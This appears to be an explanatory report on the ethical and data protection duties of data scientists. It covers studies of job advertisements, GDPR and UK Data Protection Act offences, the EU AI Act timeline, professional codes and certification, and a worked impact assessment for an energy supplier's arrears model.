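The short list finds only 4 of the 25 real tasks. Its other six matches are advertisements that describe the company as a leader in responsible AI but don't ask the applicant to do any ethics or privacy work. The broad list finds 19 of the 25, but 81 of its 100 matches are wrong. For example, "compliance" may refer to building regulations, and "risk" to the chance that a borrower will default. Both lists miss a hospital's advertisement for someone to "check that predictions work equally well for patients who need an interpreter", because it uses none of the expected words.

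The figures also depend on the denominator. If the 1,000 advertisements came from a collection of 100,000 for every kind of job, the broad list's 10 per cent would be only 0.1 per cent of the whole collection.

Real keyword counts have these faults too. *Development of a Job Advertisement Analysis for Assessing Data Science Competencies* (Vogt, Voigt and colleagues, 2023) searched 5,398 advertisements from the job site Jooble. "Responsibility" and "accountability" were among the 25 most common skills, but these words can also describe duties unrelated to ethics, such as a sales manager's accountability for a target. "Security" was among the most common topics, and one advertisement contained terms from that group 38 times. The group includes "network security" and "web security", which may have nothing to do with personal data. Vogt and colleagues recommend searching for phrases of two or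 three words because single words lack context. That would remove many false matches, but as the invented example shows, it would also miss employers who describe the duty in their own words.

### Ethics in advertisements for data scientists

Gunklach and colleagues used a topic model, software that groups sentences with similar meanings, rather than starting from a list of ethical terms. They then named the groups themselves. Of the 38 topics in their data science advertisements, one is "Data Protection", whose typical words include "privacy" and "compliance", and none is about ethics. The data protection topic has a count of 519, compared with 1,982 for machine learning.

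They also sorted the advertisements into nine roles and listed the topics most typical of each. Data protection is on the list for data engineers but not for "applied data scientists" (the largest group, with 5,741 advertisements) or "research data scientists". Employers seem to see privacy more as a matter of who can access the data than of how a model uses it.

Some employers may have mentioned ethics even though it is absent from these lists, which contain only the most typical topics. Gunklach and colleagues also discarded 143,222 of the 219,966 sentences, about two-thirds, as irrelevant to data science. They did this to remove text such as company descriptions, but they could also have removed sentences about treating people fairly.

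Employers' priorities look much the same in a smaller study of soft skills, meaning abilities such as communication and teamwork. To find out which of these data scientists need, especially for dealing with bias in AI systems, de Morais Leça and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Curious, Critical Thinker, Empathetic, and Ethically Responsible*, analysed 87 LinkedIn advertisements and interviewed 11 practitioners. In the advertisements they counted:

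- 142 mentions of coordination skills, such as communication and teamwork
- 47 of engineering skills, such as problem-solving
- 24 of management skills
- 5 of innovation skills
- 3 of social responsibility

Even the three mentions of social responsibility may be an overcount. The advertisement quoted as an example of empathy asks for "customer empathy", which the company wants because it leads to better products. Another, quoted under "ethical awareness", praises "initiative, resourcefulness, and work ethic", but a work ethic is a willingness to work hard, which is different from ethical awareness. The researchers used ChatGPT to identify the skills, then checked a random fifth of the results by hand and found no false matches.

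The practitioners talked about ethics more than the employers did. They named empathy and ethical awareness among the skills they needed, and one wanted more ethics teaching because data is "a sensitive thing". But the interviewers had asked them how they identify and reduce bias, whereas nobody prompted the employers. De Morais Leça and de Souza Santos conclude that emphasis on social responsibility is growing. Advertisements collected once cannot show growth, and 3 mentions out of 221 show very little emphasis from employers.

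*Beyond Job Titles* (Cao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent collection, 36,081 LinkedIn advertisements gathered between December 2025 and October 2026, nearly all of them for internships. Cao and colleagues used a language model to divide each advertisement into passages about the team, the tasks and the qualifications. Separating tasks from qualifications is useful for studying ethics, because an employer can list knowledge of privacy law as a qualification without giving the person any privacy task. They point out that an employer can likewise ask for a statistics degree without wanting anyone to build a statistical model.

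The nine features that Cao and colleagues illustrate from the advertisements include developing machine learning models, reporting and spreadsheet skills, but not ethics or privacy. However, the researchers were looking for differences between occupations and between months, not counting mentions of ethics, so a duty that employers gave to everyone would not have stood out.

### What an advertisement can show

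Lightcast, which sells data on job advertisements, argues in *Emerging trends in AI* that advertisements are "where employers show their hand", because companies have to specify the skills they need. This argument is stronger for Python than for ethics. A company that needs a Python programmer and doesn't say so will get the wrong applicants, but few companies would have trouble filling a post because they left out "responsible AI", and few would lose applicants by including it.

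Bittle, writing for the same company, says that an advertisement also signals what kind of employer is hiring and what it values. A phrase such as "trustworthy AI" may therefore be there to impress candidates or customers. Some of the top employers in Bittle's count were professional services firms. Bittle notes that firms such as PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deloitte often hire early for new skills because they make money by explaining new fields to clients. These firms may sell advice on ethics as well as apply ethical rules to their own projects.

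To see whether the law might be another motive, Hiring Lab compared each country's share of "responsible AI" advertisements with several measures of how strongly the country regulates AI, taken from a Stanford University database. It found no link. The Netherlands, Switzerland and Sweden had high shares despite limited regulation. With only 22 countries and shares mostly between 0 and 2 per cent, a modest effect would be hard to detect. Hiring Lab offers two explanations that would weaken any link. Companies may use the phrase to build a reputation, and multinationals often publish nearly the same advertisement in every country, so a Dutch advertisement might reflect a decision at an American head office.

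Hiring Lab also argues that if the best level of responsible AI is above the current 1 per cent, companies are investing too little in reducing risks. This treats a phrase in an advertisement as an investment, but a bank could train all its data scientists in privacy without mentioning it when hiring, or mention responsible AI in every advertisement and train nobody.

Employers also leave out duties that they take for granted. A hospital, for example, may not mention medical confidentiality because it expects every applicant to know about it. Some employers may have given the duty to somebody else, although specialist posts were rare in the 2022 study *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, which gathered only 79 suitable advertisements for AI ethicists from three job sites and several mailing lists. Wiese and colleagues add that advertisements are unlikely to mention some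 qualities the work demands, such as the bravery to recommend something that will cost the company money.

For these reasons, an advertisement that doesn't mention ethics or privacy is weak evidence that a data scientist has no ethical duties. A mention in the company's description of itself is also weak evidence that the job includes such duties. A specific task is better evidence, because an employer that asks applicants to "carry out privacy impact assessments before modelling starts" has at least decided what the person will do and when, though the advertisement cannot show whether the assessments take place.

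Changes in how employers write advertisements also weaken comparisons over time. In one of Cao and colleagues' analyses, the software grouped advertisements largely by whether employers had posted them before or after January 2026, and these groups also differed in format and length. A longer advertisement has more room for a word such as "privacy", so the share that mention it could rise even if employers expected nothing new. None of the keyword shares is adjusted for this. Hiring Lab did check whether a changing mix of occupations explained its results, and found that it did not.

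Yener and colleagues treat advertisements as signals from organisations, not as measures of employment. They repeat an earlier warning that online advertisements over-represent highly skilled jobs and do not necessarily match who gets hired. One advertisement may fill ten posts or none. Wiese and colleagues' data end in 2023 and Hiring Lab's in March 2025, so the keyword shares are also out of date for such a fast-moving field. In Yener and colleagues' advertisements from summer 2025, more than half of the employers looking for privacy staff mentioned AI.

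## Which duties come from the law and which from professional codes?

Data protection law and the EU's AI Act place nearly all their duties on organisations, whose managers pass them on to data scientists as instructions. A few criminal offences apply to individuals directly. Professional codes also address individuals, including people who never joined the body that wrote the code, but that body can at most withdraw a membership or certificate.

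### Data protection law and the controller

The main European law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Britain kept it after leaving the EU and has since amended its own version, most recently through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. All of the Act's changes to data protection law are now in force, according to *Anonymisation*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

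Most of the GDPR's duties take the form "the controller shall". Article 5 sets out the principles, such as using data only for the purposes for which the organisation collected them, and makes the controller responsible for following them and for being able to prove it. When the controller is a hospital, its staff have to do the work, and much of it, like choosing a table's columns or deleting a file, goes to whoever handles the data.

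| GDPR article | What the controller must do | What is likely to reach the data scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Use personal data only for stated purposes, and no more of them than those purposes need | Justifying each column in the table |
| 25 | Build these principles into the method from the design stage onwards | Replacing names with codes, coarsening exact details, limiting who can open the results |
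| 30 | Keep a written record of purposes, types of data and, where possible, deletion dates | Telling the record-keeper about a new use |
| 32 | Keep data as secure as the risk demands | Working on the approved server, encrypting files |
| 33 | Report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours where feasible | Reporting a lost laptop or a misdirected file at once |
| 35 | Assess the impact before any high-risk processing starts | Describing the data, the method, the risks and the remedies |

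The right-hand column is not law. It lists what a hospital would probably have to ask of its data scientists in order to comply.

Article 25 lets the controller weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk, so a hospital could reasonably decline an expensive measure that would prevent a small harm. A data scientist is often the only person who can tell managers how much a safeguard would reduce accuracy, and so influences a decision that the law assigns to someone else. The article's second paragraph makes no allowance for cost. It requires the controller to process, by default, only the data that each purpose needs. This limit covers how much data the controller collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them.

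Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It specifies three cases in particular:

- automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale use of specially protected data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

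The hospital's attendance model would probably need a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 because it uses health data. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks to people and set out measures to address them. The controller must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before the processing starts. Article 35 does not mention analysts, although they may be the only people able to describe the processing accurately.

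One article, Article 29, does apply to staff directly. Anyone who works under the controller's authority and has access to personal data may process them only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Article 32 obliges the controller to ensure that they comply. This duty of obedience would forbid an analyst to look up a neighbour's appointments, but it gives the analyst no ground for refusing when the clinic manager asks for the counselling notes to go into the model.

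If the hospital hires an outside analytics firm, that firm is a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 obliges it to tell the hospital immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. The GDPR places no equivalent duty on the hospital's own analysts, so a data scientist who moves from the firm to the hospital may no longer work under a legal duty to report unlawful instructions.

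Regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the principles in Article 5. For most of the other articles in the table, the maximum is €10 million or 2 per cent. The organisation pays these fines, not its data scientists.

### Offences that an individual can commit

Countries can add criminal offences of their own. Section 170 of the British *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain, disclose or keep personal data without the controller's consent. This could apply to a data scientist who takes a table of personal data to their next job.

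The offence depends on whether the controller consented, not on whether the people described in the data did. An analyst who copied the counselling notes and passed them to an insurer without the hospital's consent would commit the offence. An analyst who added the notes to the attendance model at the manager's request would not, even though the callers never agreed and the hospital might be breaking the GDPR.

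Section 171 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified data without the consent of the controller that de-identified them. The Act counts data as de-identified when nobody can attribute them to a specific person without further information. The hospital's team would have had the controller's consent when the 91-year-old woman's row appeared, because it joined the tables on the hospital's instructions. A contractor who received the file and matched it against the electoral roll out of curiosity would not have had consent. Parliament has barely altered the section since 2018, though by April 2026 the defence for people who act to prevent or detect crime also covered investigating it.

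The Act protects people who test whether de-identification works. They must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, intend no damage or distress, and notify the regulator or the controller without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible. A data scientist who attacks a published data set to show its weakness therefore has a defence, but could lose it by waiting a month to tell the controller in order to write the paper first.

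Section 173 specifically includes employees. If a patient asks to see the data a hospital holds about them, and an analyst deletes the patient's risk score to prevent its disclosure, the analyst commits an offence. The analyst has a defence if they can prove that the deletion would have happened anyway, for example under a routine schedule.

According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Data Protection Act 2018*, courts can punish offences under the Act only with a fine, and the police have no power of arrest for them. The ICO's *Qonain Hussain* (2025) describes a typical case, in which an employee who handled accident claims opened 1,550 customer records over seven months in 2020, many of them outside working hours or while on leave. A court fined him £1,500 in October 2025.

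Prosecutors can seek heavier sentences under other laws. The ICO's *Herefordshire employee handed suspended sentence for illegally accessing personal information* (2026) concerns a new council worker who opened about 490 records and downloaded 94 documents in four days. The files included medical records and assessments of children, some from families he knew. He pleaded guilty under the Computer Misuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and received two months' imprisonment suspended for a year, 120 hours of unpaid work and £2,000 in costs. He had opened a third as many records as the claims handler, but the choice of law and the sensitivity of the files help explain his heavier sentence.

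Courts can also confiscate offenders' profits. The ICO's *Confiscation order secured following proceeds of crime hearing* (2026) reports that a man was given three months to pay a confiscation order. He had received a suspended sentence in 2024 for unlawfully accessing his employer's records. If he fails to pay, he faces three and a half years in prison and will still owe the money. In June, the ICO (2026) reported a formal caution for a former healthcare professional who had offered to disclose medical information for money. The case was connected with a breach at the London Clinic, a private hospital.

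The Financial Conduct Authority, as well as the ICO, can prosecute data protection breaches. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Financial Conduct Authority successfully prosecutes its first data protection breach* (2026), it prosecuted a former employee of the phone company Virgin Media O2 who sold customer data to a family friend. The data was used in a fraud that took more than £1.5 million from 65 investors.

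In all five cases, somebody looked up or traded records for reasons unrelated to the employer's work. Hasan, in *Data protection prosecutions and employer liability*, calls such behaviour "a perennial issue" for organisations with large databases. Five publicised cases cannot show how often prosecutors act, but the offences fit the same pattern, because all except the section 173 offence depend on acting without the controller's consent. An employee who built a harmful model with the employer's full approval would not commit those offences.

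### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose. The duties closest to a data scientist's work concern "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for selecting job applicants, scoring credit and deciding who gets public services. These duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.

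Article 10 covers data governance. The provider must manage its training, validation and test data with practices that suit the system's purpose. These include:

- recording where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them
- documenting preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning
- stating what the data are supposed to measure
- examining them for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and taking measures against those biases
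- identifying gaps in the data

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These requirements closely match what a conscientious data scientist does in the data understanding and data preparation phases of CRISP-DM, though the CRISP-DM guide contains nothing specific on ethics for those phases. If the hospital were in the EU, its attendance model might not be classed as high-risk as a scheduling tool. It would be much harder to avoid that classification for the surgical department's later use of the score to decide who gets a place on the waiting list.

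Providers do not have to follow Article 10 yet. These rules would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July and is the first formal set of amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

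| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and the duty on staff AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans, including one on generating non-consensual sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including data governance, for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the dates for high-risk systems. Under those dates, a bank that trains a credit-scoring model in December 2026 has another year before it must meet Article 10, although the GDPR already applies to the same data. According to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the amendments keep the risk-based approach and mainly adjust deadlines and supervisors' powers.

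To find out whether a model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group, a team needs to know people's ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act allowed teams to use it to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for this processing among the omnibus's main changes. The wider basis helps data scientists test for fairness, but organisations may also hold more sensitive data about people as a result.

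The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the 2024 text obliged providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists AI literacy among the areas the omnibus changes, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in a database of technology rules, still classes the duty as a requirement on organisations. Staff who receive the training have no duty under the article, and in many companies data scientists would be the people giving it.

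A separate omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR. In July 2026, Addleshaw Goddard reported that it still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### What the professional codes contain

The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) apply to everyone who collects, processes, analyses or presents data or who develops and deploys models, "regardless of job title, profession, level, or field of degree". According to the association's magazine, Amstat News (2023), the 2016 version already covered anyone who used statistics but called them statisticians. The revision replaced the word with "statistical practitioner" to include data science and analytics. The February 2022 text is still the one the association publishes. Amstat News (2024) reported that the association's board had also approved in principle a draft statement on ethical principles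 in AI for practitioners.

The ethical practitioner "protects people's privacy and the confidentiality of data concerning them", wherever the data came from, and "refrains from collecting or using more data than is necessary". The practitioner uses data only as people's consent permits or, where the law does not require consent, considers their interests and welfare. This clause explicitly covers repurposed data and the linking of data sets. The practitioner also does not knowingly carry out work that would "exploit vulnerable populations or create or perpetuate unfair outcomes".

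These clauses cover nearly everything that went wrong at the hospital. The counselling notes were repurposed data, and the joined table held more detail than its purpose required. The double-booking scheme would have created an unfair outcome. The managers who took 90 per cent accuracy as proof of success should have been told about the model's limitations, and the surgical department should have received guidance on reusing it. The GDPR would have covered the repurposed notes and the excess detail, but it has much less to do with the managers' misunderstanding, because no law requires an analyst to compare a model with a simple rule.

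The guidelines are worded less strictly than the law. They describe what "the ethical statistical practitioner" does, with verbs such as "considers", "seeks" and "strives". Practitioners should also follow laws and policies "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise", an exception that legislators would be unlikely to write into law.

An appendix adds duties for organisations, which should protect practitioners who follow the guidelines and provide a workplace where nobody intimidates or coerces them. When staff raise ethical issues, managers should represent them fairly to the organisation's leaders. The appendix is the only part of the guidelines that deals with an employer who wants an unethical result, but the association cannot make a hospital or a bank follow it.

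The *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) of the ACM, the computing society whose code Spector mentioned, is also meant for all computing professionals, not just members. Under principle 1.6, "Respect privacy", professionals should collect only the minimum personal information necessary and take special care when merging data collections, because the merged data can reveal what the separate collections did not. This is the clause that best fits the hospital's joined tables. Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", includes a duty to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing, but misguided reports can also do damage.

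In Britain, the Royal Statistical Society and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries published *A Guide for Ethical Data Science* in 2019. It has five themes: value to society, avoiding harm, professional competence, trustworthiness, and accountability and oversight. The theme of avoiding harm includes protecting privacy and speaking up about possible harm. The guide supplements the two bodies' existing codes of conduct and creates no penalties of its own.

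The codes agree on the main duties, which are to use little data, respect the purpose for which people gave it, and watch for harm to groups. They differ most on what to do when someone else is at fault. The ACM code treats whistleblowing as a possible response. The American Statistical Association's guidelines are more cautious about accusations. They tell practitioners to clarify the facts before alleging misconduct, complain discreetly to the relevant institution, and avoid publicly discrediting the accused during an investigation. They also tell practitioners to discourage retaliation against people who responsibly report problems. This advice mainly suits scientific misconduct, such as a colleague's invented results, and helps less when the relevant institution is the employer that ordered the work.

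### Certificates for data scientists

A professional body has some hold over the people it certifies because it can withdraw their certificates. The British scheme comes from the Alliance for Data Science Professionals, whose members include the Royal Statistical Society, BCS (the Chartered Institute for IT) and the National Physical Laboratory. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *The Alliance for Data Science Professionals*, the Alliance's aims include holding certified members accountable and creating a single searchable public register of them.

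The American Statistical Association adopted the same standards. Its board approved a certification scheme in September 2024, and Amstat News announced the launch on 1 April 2026. The association's *Guidelines for Voluntary Professional Data Science Certification* (2026) require two years' experience for the Data Science Professional certificate and five for the Advanced Data Science Professional certificate. For both, applicants submit a portfolio of their work and training for other data scientists to review, and there is no examination.

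The Alliance for Data Science Professionals' *Guidance and Process*, written for advanced applicants, sets out five skill areas:

| Area | Subject | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Data privacy and stewardship | Assessing risks, encrypting or pseudonymising data, responding to a loss of data |
| B | Acquiring, engineering and storing data | Linking data sets, recording where data came from, handling missing values |
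| C | Defining problems and working with stakeholders | Agreeing criteria for success, measuring and reducing bias |
| D | Analysis, modelling and visualisation | Choosing models and ways of judging them |
| E | Evaluation and reflection | Reviewing projects, behaving ethically, keeping skills up to date |

Ethics belongs to area E, but the Alliance also wants evidence of it in applicants' examples for the other areas. The application form includes a reminder to cover "ethical issues that you have had to consider, resolve or act upon". Suggested evidence of ethical behaviour includes managing the risks of biased data, making sure that sensitive data are used only for their agreed purpose, and limiting how long the organisation keeps data. The Alliance also lists questions about the model, such as how somebody could use it for an unintended purpose.

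This test is stricter than those in most of the role frameworks, because applicants must describe something they did, and being aware of ethics is not enough. The evidence is still the applicant's own account of examples they chose, so a data scientist could describe one well-handled project and leave out the one with the counselling notes.

Advanced applicants need deep competence in area E and two other areas, but only general knowledge of the remaining two. Those who choose areas B and D therefore need only general knowledge of data privacy, which they can show with a list of qualifications and training courses. The Alliance's definition of general knowledge mentions understanding and being "aware of the area of work", but not having protected any data. Area E partly makes up for this because it includes using sensitive data only for their agreed purpose. However, applicants do not have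 to meet every criterion, as long as their evidence for each area reaches the required level on balance.

The requirement is lower still for the ordinary certificate. The American Statistical Association's *Professional Competence* requires applicants to show applied knowledge of three areas but allows "limited" understanding of the other two. The association describes the experience needed for limited understanding as minimal, such as some reading and education in the subject. The Alliance has a defensible reason for this flexibility, since data engineers and modellers do different work and no one is expert in everything. Even so, it lets senior data scientists specialise in areas other than privacy, but does not let them neglect evaluation and reflection in the same way. The evidence it accepts for the privacy area includes finding opportunities for "efficient and creative reuse of data",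 which describes fairly well what the hospital did with its counselling notes.

The first group of certified data scientists numbered thirteen, according to NPL's *New Data Science awards welcomed by the National Statistician* (July 2022). Four of them worked for NPL, which is a member of the Alliance for Data Science Professionals. A later Royal Statistical Society announcement, *Alliance for Data Science Professionals launches University Accreditation*, gives no total. It says that graduates of approved degrees become eligible to apply for the ordinary certificate, and that the Alliance is still working towards a chartered award with the Privy Council, which grants such titles in Britain.

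Cost is unlikely to keep data scientists from applying for certification. The Royal Statistical Society's *Advanced Data Science Professional (AdvDSP) Certification* gives the annual fee as £50, in addition to the society's membership fee. But data scientists have little to lose by not applying, because employers are free to hire people without the certificate.

### What happens to someone who breaks the rules

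The American Statistical Association's *Disciplinary Matters* sets out the grounds on which the association's board can revoke a certificate. They include wilfully acting against the interests of the profession, which covers breaches of the ethical guidelines. Anyone accused can respond, and a committee investigates. After taking legal advice, the board can revoke the certificate, issue advice or a warning, or exonerate the person. Someone who loses the certificate has 30 days to appeal.

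When the American Statistical Association revokes a certification, it removes the person's name from its list, keeps the fees and makes "no other public report". Under the association's *Maintenance of Certification*, people also lose their certified status when they stop paying, and they may give it up at any time. An employer who does not find a name on the list therefore cannot tell whether the person broke the guidelines, stopped paying or never applied.

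British certificate holders are in a similar position, although their public register is meant to cover every society in the Alliance. According to *Data Science Professional Certification*, a page by The OR Society, the British society for operational research, holders commit to an independent code of conduct. Those who break it could lose the certificate, but not their right to work.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Heaviest consequence for the data scientist |
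|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR duties of the controller | The employer | Data protection regulators | None directly; the organisation pays the fine |
| GDPR Article 29 | Staff, who must follow instructions | In practice, the employer | Dismissal |
| UK Data Protection Act, sections 170, 171 and 173 | Individuals | The ICO, other prosecutors and the courts | A fine and a criminal record |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Individuals | Prosecutors and the courts | Prison |
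| EU AI Act, Articles 4 and 10 | Providers and, for Article 4, deployers | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | None directly |
| American Statistical Association guidelines | Everyone in statistical practice, in principle | The association, for those it has certified | Loss of the certificate |
| ACM code | All computing professionals, in principle | The ACM, for its members | Loss of membership |
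| Alliance certificate | Holders | The society that awarded it | Loss of the certificate |

The law therefore carries strong penalties, mostly for organisations, while the codes set duties for individuals but are weakly enforced. The difference matters most when an employer's instructions conflict with a code. If the clinic manager insists on using the counselling notes, a data scientist who obeys commits none of the British offences described here and is unlikely to hear from a professional body unless somebody complains. Refusing would follow the American guidelines, but the data scientist may then face discipline from an employer that never adopted them. An employer can close this gap by requiring staff, in their contracts, to follow a code.

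Going outside the organisation is riskier. If the data scientist gave the notes to a journalist to prove the story, they would be disclosing them without the controller's consent. The Data Protection Act has a defence for people who act with a view to journalistic publication and reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest, but the defendant has to prove it. Describing the practice without handing over any records would avoid the offence, but the data scientist might still be dismissed.

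In medicine or law, a professional body's decision can end someone's career because nobody may practise without its licence. According to Amstat News' *ASA to Begin Program of Voluntary Individual Accreditation of Statisticians*, the American Statistical Association preferred the word "accreditation" for an earlier scheme for statisticians because other professions sometimes require "certification" before a person can practise. Its data science certification is also voluntary, and the *Introduction* to the rules states that not having the certificate should never by itself count as evidence of incompetence. A data scientist who lost the certificate for misusing patients' records could still apply for a job at another hospital, and would not have to mention the loss unless the hospital asked.

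## How is the duty carried out at each stage of a project?

Courts and professional bodies rarely act against a data scientist who follows an employer's instructions, so it is mostly up to the people on a project to protect those whose data they use. This section uses the example of an invented energy supplier with 50,000 household customers in Britain to show how they can do it. The supplier's head of collections, whose team recovers unpaid bills, asks the company's data scientist to predict which customers will fall behind on payments in the next six months.

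Real suppliers have reason to want such a forecast. According to *Debt strategy update*, by Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, household energy debt had reached £4.43 billion by June 2025, 71 per cent more than in 2023. The number of households in debt had not risen dramatically, which suggests that some customers were falling further into debt. *New rise in energy debt highlights urgent need for social tariff* (2026), by the debt charity StepChange, puts the total for the first quarter of 2026 at £4.79 billion.

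### Deciding what the prediction is for

The head of collections has not told the data scientist what the company will do with the list. The company could telephone the customers early, offer them a repayment plan and check that they are on the cheapest tariff, or it could demand deposits and start the disconnection process. Both plans would use much the same data and the same model. If the list wrongly includes a customer who would have paid, the first plan results in a needless phone call, while the second results in a demand for a deposit and the threat of disconnection.

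The data scientist therefore asks the head of collections which it is, and asks the customer support manager how people in difficulty react to a warning letter. The data scientist also needs to define "falling behind". Ofgem uses "arrears" for debt with no repayment plan, which makes up nearly three-quarters of the total. Under this definition, a customer who owes £900 but has agreed to pay back £30 a month is not in arrears. A model built on it would predict partly who owes money and partly who never agreed to a plan, perhaps because the supplier's calls went unanswered. That is the right group if the aim is to offer plans to people who lack them. The data scientist records the definition as a bill unpaid for 60 days with no repayment plan.

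The Open Data Institute's *Data Ethics Canvas*, a worksheet from a British non-profit, suits this stage. Its open questions, which a team discusses at the start and returns to later, include what the main purpose of using the data is and who could be negatively affected. The head of collections would probably answer the first with "to reduce bad debt", an answer that fits both plans. The canvas helps only if someone in the discussion asks what the company will do to the people on the list.

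A project also needs someone with the authority to choose. Under the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), every project needs a senior responsible owner, a manager who is responsible for its main risks. The framework is for the public sector, but a company can borrow the idea, and the supplier gives the role to its director of customer services. She decides that staff may use the list to offer help but not to threaten, penalise or disconnect anyone. The data scientist writes this in a one-page project brief, which the director signs.

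Her choice fits the supplier's licence, which already requires it to treat customers fairly. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) adds good practice without replacing existing obligations. It advises companies to define outcomes and risks at the outset, make clear who is accountable and arrange "robust independent challenge". Companies can discuss regulatory questions about novel or uncertain uses of AI with Ofgem's AI Reg Lab.

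The project could also end here if a simpler method works well enough. The government advises teams to consider other solutions if they cannot explain how data or AI solves a defined problem. A rule such as "call everyone whose last payment failed" needs one column of data and no machine learning. The data scientist tests it on last year's records and finds that it identifies about half of the customers who later fell behind. If it had identified nearly all of them, there would have been no good reason to build a model or collect more data.

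### Assessing the impact

The supplier next has to find out whether it needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Few data scientists could tell from Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the GDPR, whether a billing model counts as high-risk. The ICO's *Examples of processing ‘likely to result in high risk’* is more specific. The regulator requires an assessment for large-scale profiling, such as profiling of smart-meter data, and for matching personal data from several sources. The supplier plans to profile all its customers and to join billing, payment and meter records, so it needs an assessment on both grounds.

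According to the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, a project that is not on the list usually needs an assessment if it has two risk factors, but a single factor can be enough. An organisation that decides against an assessment should record its reasons.

The supplier's assessment might begin like this, under the four parts that Article 35 requires:

| Required part | What the supplier writes |
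|---|---|
| A description of the processing and its purposes | Two years of billing and payment records for 50,000 customers; a monthly score; a list that goes only to the support team, so that it can offer help |
| An assessment of necessity and proportionality | A simple rule based on failed payments finds about half of those who fall behind; the model should find more |
| An assessment of the risks to people | Unwelcome calls; a leak that reveals who is short of money; later use of the list for disconnection; more mistakes about some groups than others |
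| The measures to address those risks | No names in the working table; access for three people; tests by age and sex; a written ban on other uses |

The ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* lists seven steps: identifying the need, describing the processing, considering whom to consult, assessing necessity, assessing risks, finding measures to reduce them, and signing off. The data scientist contributes most to the description and the risks. Consultation is easy to skip, but the ICO expects organisations to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, unless there is a good reason not to. The supplier holds a meeting and invites twenty customers who have been in debt. Most would welcome a call, but several say they would take it for a scam, so the support manager decides to write first. If the company had ignored their advice, it would have had to document why.

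The team judges how serious a risk is by its likelihood and severity together. A needless call is likely, but the harm is mild. A customer who depends on medical equipment at home is very unlikely to lose power because of a misused list, but the harm would be grave. The ICO counts both a high probability of minor harm to many people and a significant chance of very serious harm as possible high risks.

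The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's regulators, has drafted a more detailed form. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has one table for threats posed by the processing as the team designed it, and another for accidents, breaches and malfunctions. Separating them is useful because teams find it easier to think about hackers than about their own plans. A customer frightened by a call that the model was built to trigger belongs in the first table, and a stolen list in the second. The template does not apply to a British supplier. EDPB (2026) describes it as open for comments until 9 June, after which the board would finalise it and the regulators would begin to adopt it.

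Each organisation decides who signs the assessment. The ICO's *Risks and data protection impact assessments (DPIA)* suggests "a project lead or senior manager". The sample form in the ICO's *Step 7* has separate lines for who approves the measures, who approves the remaining risks, and who accepts or overrules the data protection officer's advice. This officer advises the organisation on data protection law and monitors whether it complies. The organisation may overrule the officer's advice, even on whether the project can go ahead, if it records its reasons.

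A project lead has an obvious interest in the decision, so the supplier gives it to the director and excludes the head of collections. The data scientist does not sign the decision but has a good deal of influence over it, because a director who reads "customer contact data" will not guess that it includes whatever call-centre staff typed about a caller's divorce.

### Choosing the data

The data scientist next lists every column the company could supply and asks what each is for. The UK government recommends such a list, recording for each item of data why it is necessary and proportionate and what would happen without it. The EDPB's template adds who receives the item and how long the organisation keeps it, with a justification for each.

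| Data held | Why the supplier has it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and payments, last two years | To run the account | Keep |
| Name, address, phone number | To run the account | Replace with a random code |
| Half-hourly smart-meter readings | To bill by time of use | Use monthly totals only |
| Notes of calls | To deal with the customer's query | Leave out |
| Register of customers who need extra support in a power cut | To keep them safe | Leave out of the model |
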